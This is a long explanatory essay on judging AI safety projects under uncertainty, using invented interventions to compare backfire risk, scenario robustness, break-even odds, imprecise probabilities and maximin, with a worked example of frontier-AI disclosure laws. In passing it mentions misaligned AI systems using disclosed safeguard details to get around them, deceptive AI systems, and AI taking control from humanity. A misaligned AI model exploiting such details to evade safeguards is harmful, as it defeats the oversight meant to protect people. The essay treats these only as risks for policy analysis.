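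An evaluator should therefore ask how long the search for downsides took, who did it, and whether any of them wanted the project to fail. People who have spent a year planning a project are likely to miss reasons to cancel it.

### When caution goes too far

A strict limit on harm can rule out an intervention that does more good than harm on average. A funder who turns down B avoids an expected loss of 12.5 units but gives up expected gains of 0.35 × 20 + 0.3 × 30, or 16 units. B also improves the average outcome in both scenarios. Refusing it makes sense only if the funder gives losses extra weight, or thinks causing harm is worse than letting the same harm happen. Many people think that, and it is a respectable moral view, but a funder who relies on it should say so, because it does not follow from the figures.

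Insisting on a small downside can also push people towards work that matters less. Trying to write a great novel, for example, has a relatively limited downside, but few people would recommend it as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* observes that the features that make a project promising also make its mistakes do more harm. It is worse to set back work on an important problem than on a trivial one, and each newcomer to a neglected field has more effect on its direction.

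In a talk about avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer noticed that audiences tend to reduce the subject to either "doing projects is good" or "don't do projects", when they wanted people to reason carefully about each case. Schmied worries that overconfidence makes people in AI safety too quick to act. Schmied still puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at about 60 percent, but with very little confidence in that figure.

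Extreme caution is easiest to justify when a loss would be permanent. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* borrows Nassim Taleb's advice to make many bets but limit how much ruin each could bring. A funder can recover from a hundred wasted grants, but no later success can make up for a mistake that ends civilisation. This is a reason to give the tail average more weight as losses become harder to reverse, but not to reject every project that might waste money or embarrass its supporters.

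Precautions can often reduce a harm without giving up the project. Guest and colleagues, who expect alignment work to be highly beneficial if people manage its risks, suggest using outside auditors to check whether a system is aligned. They also suggest that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release, and that researchers consider sharing some dual-use findings only with people working on safety. But secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to find errors, and limits on access to computing power, which Guest and colleagues also discuss, may concentrate power. An evaluator should add these side effects to the list of channels and estimate the expected loss again with the precautions in place.

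## Testing whether the effect is positive in every scenario

Of the three invented interventions, only B improves the average outcome both when alignment is easy and when it is hard, although it can do far more damage than A. Even a funder who has no idea how hard alignment will be can expect B to do some good on average.

### The claim and its proof

Let E[X | s] be an intervention's average effect in scenario s, where X is again its effect compared with the baseline. The claim is that E[X | s] > 0 for every scenario s on the list. Someone who gives each scenario a probability p(s) calculates the expected value as

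E[X] = Σ p(s) × E[X | s],

where the sum covers every scenario on the list and the probabilities add up to one. As long as the averages stay fixed, the claim is true exactly when E[X] is above zero for every possible choice of probabilities. The proof takes two steps.

1. Suppose that every average is above zero, and call the smallest one m. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so E[X] is at least m whatever the probabilities, and m is above zero.
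2. Suppose instead that E[X] is above zero for every choice of probabilities. One possible choice gives scenario s a probability of 1 and all the others 0. E[X] then equals E[X | s], so E[X | s] must be above zero. The same argument works for each scenario in turn.

Few people are certain which scenario they are in, but a negative average in one scenario can still change whether they judge an intervention to be worthwhile. If alignment is hard, A averages −0.4, and anyone who puts the chance that alignment is hard above two-thirds will calculate that A does more harm than good.

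B passes because +5 and +2 are both above zero. An optimist who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that alignment is easy values B at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2, or 4.7 units. A pessimist who puts the chance at 10 percent values it at 2.3, so both prefer B to doing nothing. A fails, and the same two people value it at +0.68 and −0.28, so they disagree about whether to do it even though it never does more than one unit of harm. C fails by a wider margin, with an average of −30 if alignment is hard.

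Informed estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so it's useful that this test doesn't depend on how likely each scenario is. But the optimist and the pessimist still have to agree on B's average effect within each scenario, which requires knowing fairly exactly how likely B is to succeed there. B's average of +2 when alignment is hard assumes a 60 percent chance of success. If the chance is 55 percent, the average is 0.55 × 30 − 0.45 × 40, or −1.5, and B fails the test.

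Some useful interventions fail the test only because they have no effect in one scenario. Suppose a method for catching deceptive AI systems takes negligible resources to use, but makes no difference if no system ever deceives anyone. Its average effect in that scenario is zero, so it fails. But its expected value is above zero for anyone who thinks deception is possible, and not below zero for anyone else, so for most decisions this is as good as passing.

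### When the intervention changes the odds

The proof assumes that the intervention doesn't change the probability of each scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the mistake of ignoring such a change with a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. A critic could make the same mistake in dismissing all of AI safety, by arguing that money spent on it is wasted whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

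The same mistake can make a harmful intervention look good. Suppose a world in which AI companies are cautious is worth 100 units and a world in which they race is worth zero. A project adds 5 units in either case, but it also attracts investors to the field, which raises the chance of a race from 20 to 30 percent. Without the project, the expected value is 0.8 × 100, or 80 units. With it, the expected value is 0.7 × 105 + 0.3 × 5, or 75 units, so the project does harm on average even though it adds value in each scenario.

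This is why a scenario should describe something that the intervention doesn't change. If the evaluator replaces "companies race" with "investors are looking for a reason to invest heavily in AI", the average for that scenario includes the harm.

On the causal view that the encyclopedia describes, the evaluator should count only how the project changes the odds. People may tend to start safety projects when a race is already likely, but that correlation is no reason to count the race against the projects.

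### How finely to divide the scenarios

An intervention passes if its average effect is above zero in every scenario on the evaluator's list, so whether the three interventions pass also depends on how the evaluator divides the possibilities into scenarios.

| Scenarios on the list | Lowest average for A | Lowest average for B | Lowest average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "alignment is easy" | +0.8 (pass) | +5 (pass) | +52 (pass) |
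| One scenario that covers both cases, at equal odds | +0.2 (pass) | +3.5 (pass) | +11 (pass) |
| "Easy" and "hard" | −0.4 (fail) | +2 (pass) | −30 (fail) |
| "Easy" and "hard", each divided by whether the project goes well | −1 (fail) | −40 (fail) | −40 (fail) |

The interventions are the same in every row. In the last row, B's hard scenario is split into two, worth +30 and −40, and B fails because the second is negative.

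Dividing a scenario into smaller ones makes the test stricter. If an intervention is positive in each of several small scenarios, it must also be positive in any scenario made by merging them, because the average of positive numbers is positive. But it can be positive in the merged scenario without being positive in every smaller one, as B's +2 shows. Anyone who uses a broad scenario therefore makes an assumption about how likely the better and worse cases inside it are, even if they never mention a probability.

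The test is meant to let people agree on an action when they disagree about the odds, so it makes sense to separate the possibilities whose odds they dispute and average over the rest. Suppose everyone accepts that B has a 60 percent chance of going well if alignment is hard, because success depends on an experiment with a known failure rate. Averaging is then fair. But suppose the 60 percent is a compromise between people who are sure B will go well because rival companies will ignore it and people who are sure it will go badly because rivals will copy it for their own ends. The evaluator should then list the two kinds of rival as separate scenarios, and B fails the test because it goes badly in one of them.

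At the finest division, each scenario specifies everything that could affect the result, so it contains only one outcome. Decision theorists say that one action *statewise dominates* another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. An intervention that is positive in every one of these scenarios statewise dominates doing nothing, so its probability of harm and its expected loss are both zero. With broader scenarios, an intervention can be positive in every one and still do harm. B, for example, passes the test with the two broad scenarios but does harm 35 percent of the time.

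Hardly any real project could help in every scenario if scenarios are divided as finely as possible, because almost anything can go wrong in some way. People who say a project helps in every scenario usually mean a handful of broad scenarios, and listeners who take this as a promise of safety misunderstand them.

### Short and convenient lists

A project passes only if its effect is positive in every scenario on the list, so leaving a scenario out can only help it pass. For example, if people who think alignment is easy write the list, they may leave out the scenario in which A and C do harm on average.

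*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020), a study by engineers who plan water systems, measured how much the choice of scenarios matters. It used a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year, and scored many possible policies against different sets of scenarios. The choice of scenarios greatly affected the scores but had relatively little effect on how the policies ranked.

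That is reassuring for a funder who only wants to pick the better of two projects, but much less so for someone who claims that a project is positive in every scenario, because that claim depends on whether each average is above or below zero. Changing the list could push every project below zero without changing which one ranks first.

The ranking can also change with the choice of scenarios. McPhail and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in airport planning, in which a fixed plan beat an adaptable one when the scenarios covered only a narrow range of future demand, but lost when they covered a wider range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* describes a similar problem in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin, where designs optimised for one group of climate scenarios differed in important ways from those optimised for another.

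One response is to use many more scenarios. Scenario lists written by people usually have about three to nine entries, while computer-generated lists in the water studies had from about a hundred to 15,000. For AI policy, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that tests each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. This avoids relying on a single contested forecast.

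A long list of scenarios can still leave out the ones where the intervention does harm. Someone could test ten thousand combinations of alignment difficulty, chip prices and the speed of progress and still miss the danger of a race, if every combination assumes that rival companies ignore the intervention. A better safeguard than a long list is to ask someone who opposes the project to add scenarios before anyone estimates the averages.

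### Good aims and bad side effects

DiGiovanni's distinction between outcome robustness and implementation robustness, which he credits to Anni Leskelä, helps in looking for missing scenarios. Outcome robustness concerns the aim, which he describes as moving some *target variable*, such as the chance that AI takes control from humanity. Implementation robustness concerns the action, which has to move the target variable the right way without moving other variables in ways that might outweigh the benefit.

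DiGiovanni illustrates this with four diagrams in which arrows stand for causes:

- In the first diagram, the intervention moves the target variable as intended, the movement makes the world better, and nothing else changes. DiGiovanni counts such an intervention as robustly better than doing nothing.
- In the second, the intervention still moves the target variable as intended, but that movement may itself make the world worse. The intervention isn't outcome-robust.
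- In the third, the intervention may push the target variable the wrong way.
- In the fourth, the intervention also changes something other than the target variable, and the world may be worse because of that.

As an example of a failure of outcome robustness, DiGiovanni suggests that it is unclear whether space colonisation by humans would be better than colonisation by misaligned AI. Both categories are very broad, and the answer may depend on exotic matters such as encounters with alien civilisations or *acausal trade*, a kind of cooperation between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other. His example of implementation failure is safety work that makes AI companies complacent, and so raises the risk it was supposed to lower. He adds that such work might increase the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

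The second example, an invented law that lowered the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point but raised the risk of dictatorship by two, fits the fourth diagram. The law affects the target variable as its designers intended, so someone who checked only the first part of implementation robustness would approve it. Evaluators can look for similar harmful side effects in most projects.

The space example is harder to use, because many funders will think alien civilisations too speculative to affect a grant. They can reasonably leave them off the list. But no list can meet DiGiovanni's standard, because he wants the case for an intervention to hold up against considerations that nobody has discovered yet. *Cluelessness* (2026) restates a broader argument that people are unaware of so many possibilities that they are clueless about the overall effects of their actions. Anyone who accepts that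 argument will doubt the averages as well as the list, and will doubt expected value estimates for the same reason. Others can still use the test, provided they claim only that an intervention is positive in the scenarios they listed.

### Testing a rule on transparency

The best evidence that some interventions have a positive effect in every scenario comes from people who disagree sharply about the future of AI. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in Asterisk, two groups of writers looked for policies they could both support. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up once AI automates AI research, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. The two groups still agreed that many actions were "sensible in any possible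 future world", including requiring frontier companies to disclose their safety measures, having independent auditors evaluate AI systems during and after training, and strengthening protection for whistleblowers.

An intervention that is positive in every scenario should win this kind of agreement, since people can support it whatever odds they give to fast or slow progress. But the agreement doesn't prove that transparency passes the test. The two groups differ mainly about how fast AI will change the world, and both could have overlooked a fact that makes a disclosure rule harmful. Transparency also covers many possible rules, so an evaluator has to choose one.

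A law could require frontier companies to publish everything important about how they develop AI, including the research methods behind their progress. The baseline is a world without the law, in which companies keep publishing what they choose and what existing laws require. The target variable is how much outsiders know about dangerous developments. More knowledge is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, because regulators and the public can't respond to a danger they don't know about. So the aim looks outcome-robust, at least if the knowledge doesn't frighten governments into a race of their own.

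Outsiders would probably also learn more under the law, although companies might put less in writing or publish reassuring reports that contain little information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this last danger "transparency washing" and argues that public disclosure makes real accountability much more likely than private disclosure does.

The side effects are more worrying. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data and staff for about eleven weeks, but removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that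 revealing what drove the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, so Anthropic had an ordinary business reason to hide it, but the danger is still plausible. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that disclosure could reveal a company's methods to competitors, and that attackers or misaligned AI systems could use details of safeguards to get around them.

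The harm the roadmap would do depends on whether rivals already know what is in it. The California report points out that publishing information competitors already have does a company little or no harm. It also suggests giving sensitive commercial information to the government instead, which it considers low-risk if the government keeps the information secure. The evaluator's scenarios should therefore cover whether rivals know the methods and whether the people who see them in confidence can keep them secret.

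The next table uses invented averages for three versions of the law. The two narrower versions require companies to publish their safety measures, their safety incidents and the overall pace of progress. One of them also requires companies to show auditors their research methods in confidence.

| Version of the law | Rivals already know the methods | Rivals don't know them and auditors keep secrets | Rivals don't know them and auditors leak |
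|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 6 − 1 = +5 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Publish the basics and show auditors the methods | 5 − 1 = +4 | 5 − 1 = +4 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Publish only the basics | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 1 = +2 |

The first number in each cell is the average benefit of better oversight, and the second is the average harm. Even the basics have an average harm of one unit, because they take work to produce and may help an attacker a little. Only the narrowest version has a positive effect in every scenario, and it does less good than the other two if rivals already know the methods.

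Losing oversight is a downside. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration in AI development. METR could discover this only because it had seen private data. The redactions made METR's own conclusions harder to check, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi regretted that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

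*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a reason to think that publishing everything would do less harm than the table assumes. It models a race in which a catastrophe at any company destroys what every company has at stake. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from one shared frontier, and each would bear all the extra danger its own research created. That would remove one reason for going too fast. But the result requires every company to publish immediately, so it gives little reassurance about a law that covers only one country.

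A critic can still challenge the narrowest version of the law by adding scenarios. Suppose that two of its three units of benefit come from governments acting on what they learn. If governments pay no attention, the law does one unit of good and one unit of harm, so its effect is no longer positive in every scenario. Its defenders can reply that disclosure has other uses. Companies may improve their practices to be seen as the best in the industry, and independent researchers may notice weaknesses that a company has missed. If these uses do even slightly more good than the law does harm, its effect is positive in this scenario too.

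A more serious scenario to add is one in which news of a company's progress makes its rivals speed up, even if they learn nothing about its methods. The law would fail the test in that scenario if the extra racing did more than two units of harm. Leaving the overall pace of progress out of the published basic information would reduce that danger, but the Asterisk article lists trends in AI capabilities among the facts that need to reach the public quickly.

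## Testing whether expected value is high

C has failed both tests so far. It does harm 60 percent of the time, and it makes things worse on average if alignment is hard. But at even odds it has the highest expected value of the three interventions, because its possible gain is so large.

### Break-even probabilities

Let q be the probability that alignment is hard. If an intervention's average effect is a when alignment is easy and b when it is hard, its expected value is

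E[X] = (1 − q) × a + q × b.

At even odds, the expected value of C is 0.5 × 52 − 0.5 × 30, or +11. The same calculation gives +3.5 for B and +0.2 for A.

When a is positive and b is negative, the expected value changes sign at q = a ÷ (a − b), the *break-even probability*. This is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 67 percent, for A and 52 ÷ 82, or about 63 percent, for C. B has no break-even probability because both of its averages are positive.

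| Intervention | Expected value | If q = 10% | If q = 50% | If q = 70% | If q = 90% | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 − 1.2q | +0.68 | +0.2 | −0.04 | −0.28 | 67% |
| B | 5 − 3q | +4.7 | +3.5 | +2.9 | +2.3 | none |
| C | 52 − 82q | +43.8 | +11 | −5.4 | −21.8 | 63% |

So C, the best bet at even odds, is also the one that the smallest change of opinion can overturn. A funder whose credence in "alignment is hard" rises from 50 to 64 percent should go from preferring C to thinking it worse than doing nothing. B overtakes C at just under 60 percent.

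Calling expected value "high" also requires a threshold. If the funder's best alternative grant is worth 8 units, C's expected value has to exceed 8 rather than zero, which is true only if q is below about 54 percent.

Every other input has a break-even point too. The difficulty of alignment can't change the sign of B's expected value, but B's success rate can. At even odds, B's expected value falls to zero if its chance of success when alignment is easy drops from 70 percent to 56. For C, the drop is from 60 percent to about 42, so C has slightly more room for error in this respect.

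For some real policies, the disputed range is far wider than the gap between 50 and 63 percent. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Wiblin said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent. Suppose a law that centralises AI development removes a fifth of that risk but adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad dictatorship. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, the law leaves the combined risk unchanged. At 50 percent it lowers the combined risk by nine points, and at 0.1 percent it raises it by almost one. A supporter of the law needs to argue that the risk is above 5 percent, but doesn't need to settle whether it is 10 or 50.

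### "Probably net positive" and "positive in expectation"

Schmied estimates a 60 percent chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but its expected value also depends on the size of the gains and losses. If the work produces an average gain of 10 units when it helps and a loss of 20 when it doesn't, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 units.

If an intervention does good with probability p and harm otherwise, its expected value is positive only when the average harm is less than p ÷ (1 − p) times the average gain. When p is 60 percent, the limit is 1.5 times the average gain. C does good only 40 percent of the time, so its average harm has to be less than two-thirds of its average gain. It is well below that limit, with an average gain of 77.5 units and an average harm of about 33. A does good 65 percent of the time, but its expected value is almost zero.

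People who say "I'm 60 percent sure this is net positive" may also mean that they are 60 percent sure of the scenario in which it helps on average. In this sense, someone who is 60 percent sure that alignment is easy is 60 percent sure that C is a good idea, and should value it at +19.2. Schmied's estimate is also 60 percent but describes something different. Neither figure gives an expected value without the sizes of the gains and losses.

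### A large project that usually achieves nothing

The placeholder figures for a very large project on misaligned AI, which gave a probability of harm of only about 0.8 percent, come from a model that Rethink Priorities released in 2023 to compare charitable projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The project would cost at least $8 billion and has a 97.3 percent chance of no effect. Any effect it does have is bad 30 percent of the time. Let G be the average gain and H the average harm. The expected value is then

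0.027 × (0.7 × G − 0.3 × H).

This is positive only if H is less than about 2.33 (0.7 ÷ 0.3) times G. The 97.3 percent affects the size of the result but not its sign, so a low probability of harm is not evidence that the project is worthwhile.

*Assessment of AI safety agendas* reports default settings in which a project that backfires increases extinction risk by 30 percent as much as a project that works reduces it. If the future at stake is worth the same in both cases, H is 0.3 × G, and the possibility of backfire reduces the expected gain by only about 13 percent. The harm would have to be nearly eight times larger to make the expected value negative.

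Rethink Priorities found that the calculated value of existential-risk projects kept changing sign when users ran the model with a long future. The model uses *Monte Carlo simulation*. It draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates what the project achieves, repeats this 150,000 times and averages the results. Nearly all the results are zero, but the rest can be enormous, so one extreme draw can determine the sign of the average. The average stabilized only after billions of draws.

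Suppose a project would prevent extinction in seven draws per million and cause it in three, with the same amount at stake each time. Its expected value is clearly positive, but about 22 percent of batches of 150,000 draws would contain no effect, and about 16 percent would show net harm. The changes of sign therefore aren't evidence that the true expected value is close to zero. One reader sensibly suggested calculating the probability of preventing extinction directly and using the random draws only for the value of doing so.

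More draws can't fix a mistake in the model. Rethink Priorities drew each quantity independently, and warned that existential-risk work might be "massively negative" if it were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space. Suppose the project has an effect, and there is a 10 percent chance of a vast future worth 1,000 units and a 90 percent chance of a smaller one worth 1 unit. If the project backfires 30 percent of the time in both, its expected value is about +40. If it backfires 60 percent of the time in the vast future and about 27 percent of the time in the smaller one, the overall chance of backfire is still 30 percent, but the expected value is about −20. The average harm is now about 3.5 times the average gain, well above the break-even ratio of 2.33.

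Nobody has shown that such a connection exists, but someone who quotes the 70 and 30 percent figures as support for a large AI project has to assume that it doesn't. The figures are also weak evidence. Rethink's staff couldn't agree on good default values and told users to place "very little trust" in them. When one reader complained that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3 percent chance of success, a staff member replied that money alone may not solve alignment if the problem is very hard, and may not be needed if it is easy. They also conceded that such a project might well have a higher chance of having some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good.

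"No effect" here means only that the project neither averted nor caused a disaster. It leaves out side effects, such as the loss of other work that the money could have paid for, so the 97.3 percent figure doesn't show that the project is almost certain to be harmless.

A model like this can easily produce a large number. Rethink found that if it allowed for a chance of rapid expansion into space, existential-risk work had an extremely high expected value almost regardless of how small that chance was. With stakes that large, a project looks excellent if it is slightly more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it and terrible if the reverse is true, so most of the dispute about expected value is about whether it is positive or negative.

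### Would a near-tie be a coincidence?

There is a simple argument that the expected value of a project is rarely close to zero. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.5 percent chance of causing an equally bad one. Its expected value is still half of what it would be with no risk of backfire. For backfire to cancel 99 percent of the value, the chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be 0.99 percent, and it would be odd for the probabilities of two such different effects to match so closely. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is much higher than 1 percent, stopping the project is a valuable intervention.

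Backfire does have to be nearly as likely as success, or more damaging, before it ruins a project. People who mention a way that a project could do harm and conclude that it is "probably a wash" haven't checked whether either condition holds. But the argument doesn't establish whether success or backfire is more likely. A gambler who knows that a coin is bent, but not which way, should still treat heads as 50 percent likely, although an exactly fair coin would be a coincidence. Similarly, a funder who thinks a project's average effect is equally likely to be +5 or −5 should value it at zero. She should also be willing to give up as much as 2.5 units to find out which it is before deciding, because half the time she would go ahead and gain 5 units, and the other half she would stay out and lose nothing.

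Karnofsky, who put the odds of doing net good at worse than 51 to 49, gave reasons why near-ties between good and harm might be common in AI. In remarks collected in *Quotes*, he said that for almost any aim in AI, some coalition is trying to do the exact opposite, whereas opponents of global health or animal welfare work mostly want to give it a lower priority. He also said that nearly anything affecting policy makes power either more or less centralised, and both can be dangerous. Giving a government a new power and letting it decide whether to use it isn't neutral either, since nobody knows who will be in office. If the same action reduces one danger and increases another, it isn't much of a coincidence when the two effects are similar in size.

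Karnofsky's remark is about the odds of helping, not the odds that the arrival of advanced AI will go well, which he also put at roughly even in the same 80,000 Hours interview. A project with near-even odds of helping can still have a high expected value. If it either gains or loses 1,000 units, it is worth +20 when the probability of a gain is 51 percent, almost twice as much as C, and −20 when the probability is 49 percent. To judge that its expected value is high, someone would have to be able to tell 51 percent from 49, or have evidence that the gains are larger than the losses. Karnofsky's reasons help explain why the odds might be close, but they don't supply that evidence.

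### Considerations that nobody has discovered

DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can know the sign at all, at least when every consequence counts equally however distant it is. His argument has three premises:

1. To justify preferring one action to another on these grounds, people need reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
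2. If they understand the possible consequences too coarsely, they have no reason to expect this ideal calculation to favour one action, or to expect a tie.
3. People do understand the consequences that coarsely, partly because many possible consequences have never occurred to them.

He concludes that nobody can ever justify preferring one action to another based on their total consequences. He thinks people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

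The discovery of gunpowder illustrates the third premise. Chinese alchemists discovered it while looking for an elixir of immortality, and they could hardly have put a probability on modern artillery. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that the standard method of calculating expected value fits such cases poorly because people can't conceive of many of the relevant futures.

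He prefers *imprecise probabilities*, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the evidence narrows the probability that alignment is hard only to between 40 and 70 percent. C's expected value then ranges from −5.4 to +19.2, and B's from +2.9 to +3.8. On this approach, one action is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. B is therefore better than doing nothing, but C is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to doing nothing.

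A funder could take the middle of the range, 55 percent, and value C at +6.9 if she has a reason to weight the two halves equally. DiGiovanni objects that she usually has no such reason. He thinks the range reflects the lack of any correct number, and that picking the middle is as arbitrary as picking any other point.

B's advantage disappears if its other inputs are imprecise too. If its chance of success when alignment is hard could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, its expected value ranges from −2 to +7.8. DiGiovanni thinks undiscovered considerations make these ranges very wide for any attempt to improve the whole future.

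The strength of the third premise depends on how often new considerations reverse people's conclusions. DiGiovanni points to a history of such reversals in effective altruism. The recent record in AI safety is less dramatic. *Quotes*, which presents the warnings about backfire from late 2025, accepts that people already knew about nearly all of them. This suggests that the list of known harms is growing slowly, though people may have heard of a harm years ago without understanding it well enough to weigh it correctly.

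### Acting on a best guess

The most common reply is that everyone has to do something, so people may as well act on their best guess. A funder can't avoid choosing, because keeping the money is also a choice. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to think one option is better, and he seems right. Someone who picks C because she must pick something can defend her decision, but she has no grounds for telling donors that C's expected value is high.

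A better reply is that best guesses are at least slightly more reliable than chance. If so, following them should do good on average, unless they are wrong mostly when the stakes are highest. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has direct evidence that this holds for guesses about total consequences, and that the possibilities people think of may be a biased sample, for example because they may notice the ones they find interesting. The reply works best where people can check their guesses. A policy team can't check whether a disclosure law improved the next million years, but it can find out within a few years whether the law led companies to report more incidents.

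Others say that unknown benefits and harms cancel out, so an estimate can ignore them. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one new consideration changes what people should expect of the rest, so they can no longer assume that the unknowns cancel out. For instance, if reviewers keep finding new harms and no new benefits, assuming that the remaining unknowns average zero looks too optimistic. An evaluator could lower the estimate instead of abandoning it, but would then have to justify the size of the reduction.

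*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats the problem as a shortage of time to work out what known facts imply. On that view, people can estimate and bound how much they are likely to have missed. This is promising for harms that follow from things people already know, such as the way companies respond to new regulation, but it helps less with facts that nobody has yet learned.

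Another argument is that refusing to compare options can leave a funder worse off. Suppose she has chosen B but regards B and C as incomparable. She agrees to swap B for C, and later swaps C for a slightly worse version of B, which she also can't compare with C. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she ends up with something plainly worse than what she started with. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes she judges each choice without regard to the earlier ones. She can protect herself by remembering that she gave up B and refusing the second swap. In any case, the possible loss is a reason to want complete preferences, but it isn't evidence about whether C's expected value is above zero.

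The dispute was still open in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* on a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The contest drew 76 essays, but its three judges, including DiGiovanni, declined to award a special prize of up to $50,000, and their minds had not "been significantly changed". They found merit in several replies, two of which are useful to a funder even if she accepts imprecise probabilities.

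Magnus Vinding objected that the all-or-nothing rule is too sensitive to the ends of the range. If q lies between 40 and 63 percent, C is better than doing nothing, but if the upper end moves to 64 percent, the rule no longer ranks the two. He suggested measuring how strongly the range favours an action. One of his measures divides the gap between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. When an action is compared with doing nothing, a score above 1 means that the whole range is positive. With q between 40 and 70 percent, A scores about 0.78, B about 7.4 and C about 0.56 (6.9 ÷ 12.3). The judge Jesse Clifton replied that the ends of the range are themselves hopelessly vague. This is a real difficulty, because widening the range for q to between 30 and 80 percent lowers C's score to about 0.34.

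Elliott Thornley argued in the winning essay that people can still rule out some options when probabilities are imprecise. B beats both A and doing nothing at every value of q between 40 and 70 percent, so the funder can drop those two. Thornley also ruled out options that no single alternative always beats, if a random choice among several alternatives would beat them on average. He then recommended choosing an option that is uniquely best at some point in the range. Both B and C qualify, since C is best when q is below about 60 percent and B is best above that.

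Clifton thought this too weak a reason to override other moral views. He gave the example of someone working for a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be the best option under one plausible set of probabilities, but under another it might be terrible, and leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development would be better.

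## Choosing which claim a decision needs

A funder who has all the figures for A, B and C still needs a rule for choosing between them. Four common rules lead to four different choices.

| Rule | Choice | Claim a proposer has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest expected value | C (+11) | High expected value, compared with the other options |
| Accept only interventions that improve the average outcome in every scenario | B (+5 and +2) | Positive sign across scenarios |
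| Accept only interventions with an expected loss of at most 1 | A (0.35) | Low backfire risk, with harm measured by expected loss |
| Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome | No action (0) | None of the three is enough |

Doing nothing also keeps backfire risk under the cap, so low backfire risk is a sufficient criterion only for a body that approves or blocks projects, such as a university ethics board.

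### When nobody knows the odds

The usual argument for maximising expected value is that luck tends to even out over many decisions, so always choosing the option with the highest average should produce the highest total. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) defends the rule even for people who have no idea of the odds. Harsanyi thought they should treat every possibility as equally likely, which gives C its +11 here.

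But the answer then depends on how people divide the possibilities. Suppose the funder splits "alignment is hard" into two scenarios, according to whether company leaders can recognise the remaining problems, and C averages −30 in both. If all three scenarios are treated as equally likely, C's expected value is (52 − 30 − 30) ÷ 3, or about −2.7, and B becomes the best choice at +3. The best choice changes even though the funder has learned nothing new, because equal odds chosen out of ignorance depend on how the scenarios are listed and not on evidence about how likely each one is.

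### Judging by the worst case

Decision theorists call the rule in the last row *maximin*, because it maximises the minimum. The philosopher John Rawls used it in a thought experiment about people who choose the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought maximin was rational under three conditions:

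- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The safest option guarantees a result she can live with, and she cares little about doing better.
- The other options could turn out in ways she could not accept.

Rawls's imaginary choice was also permanent. He agreed that maximin is a poor guide to most uncertain choices, and gave an example. If one gamble pays either 0 or 100 and another pays either 0.01 or 1, maximin favors the second because its worst payoff is 0.01 higher. Choosing it makes sense only for someone who can't survive without that 0.01.

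Rawls's argument for maximin gives little support to a funder who uses the rule to justify doing nothing about AI. If alignment is hard, inaction may end in catastrophe, so it may not meet the second condition.

His argument also concerns how bad the outcome could be, whereas the table shows the difference an intervention makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his reasoning to buying insurance. A homeowner whose house never burns down would have been better off without the policy, so insurance fails the requirement of a gain in every scenario. Its worst case, measured as a difference from the baseline, is a wasted premium, which is worse than zero. But her worst outcome is a fire without insurance, so if she applies maximin to outcomes, she should buy the policy. An emergency shutdown system for AI might be similar, with a small loss if alignment is easy and a large benefit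 if it is hard. A funder worried about catastrophe should want such a system even though it fails two of the rules in the table.

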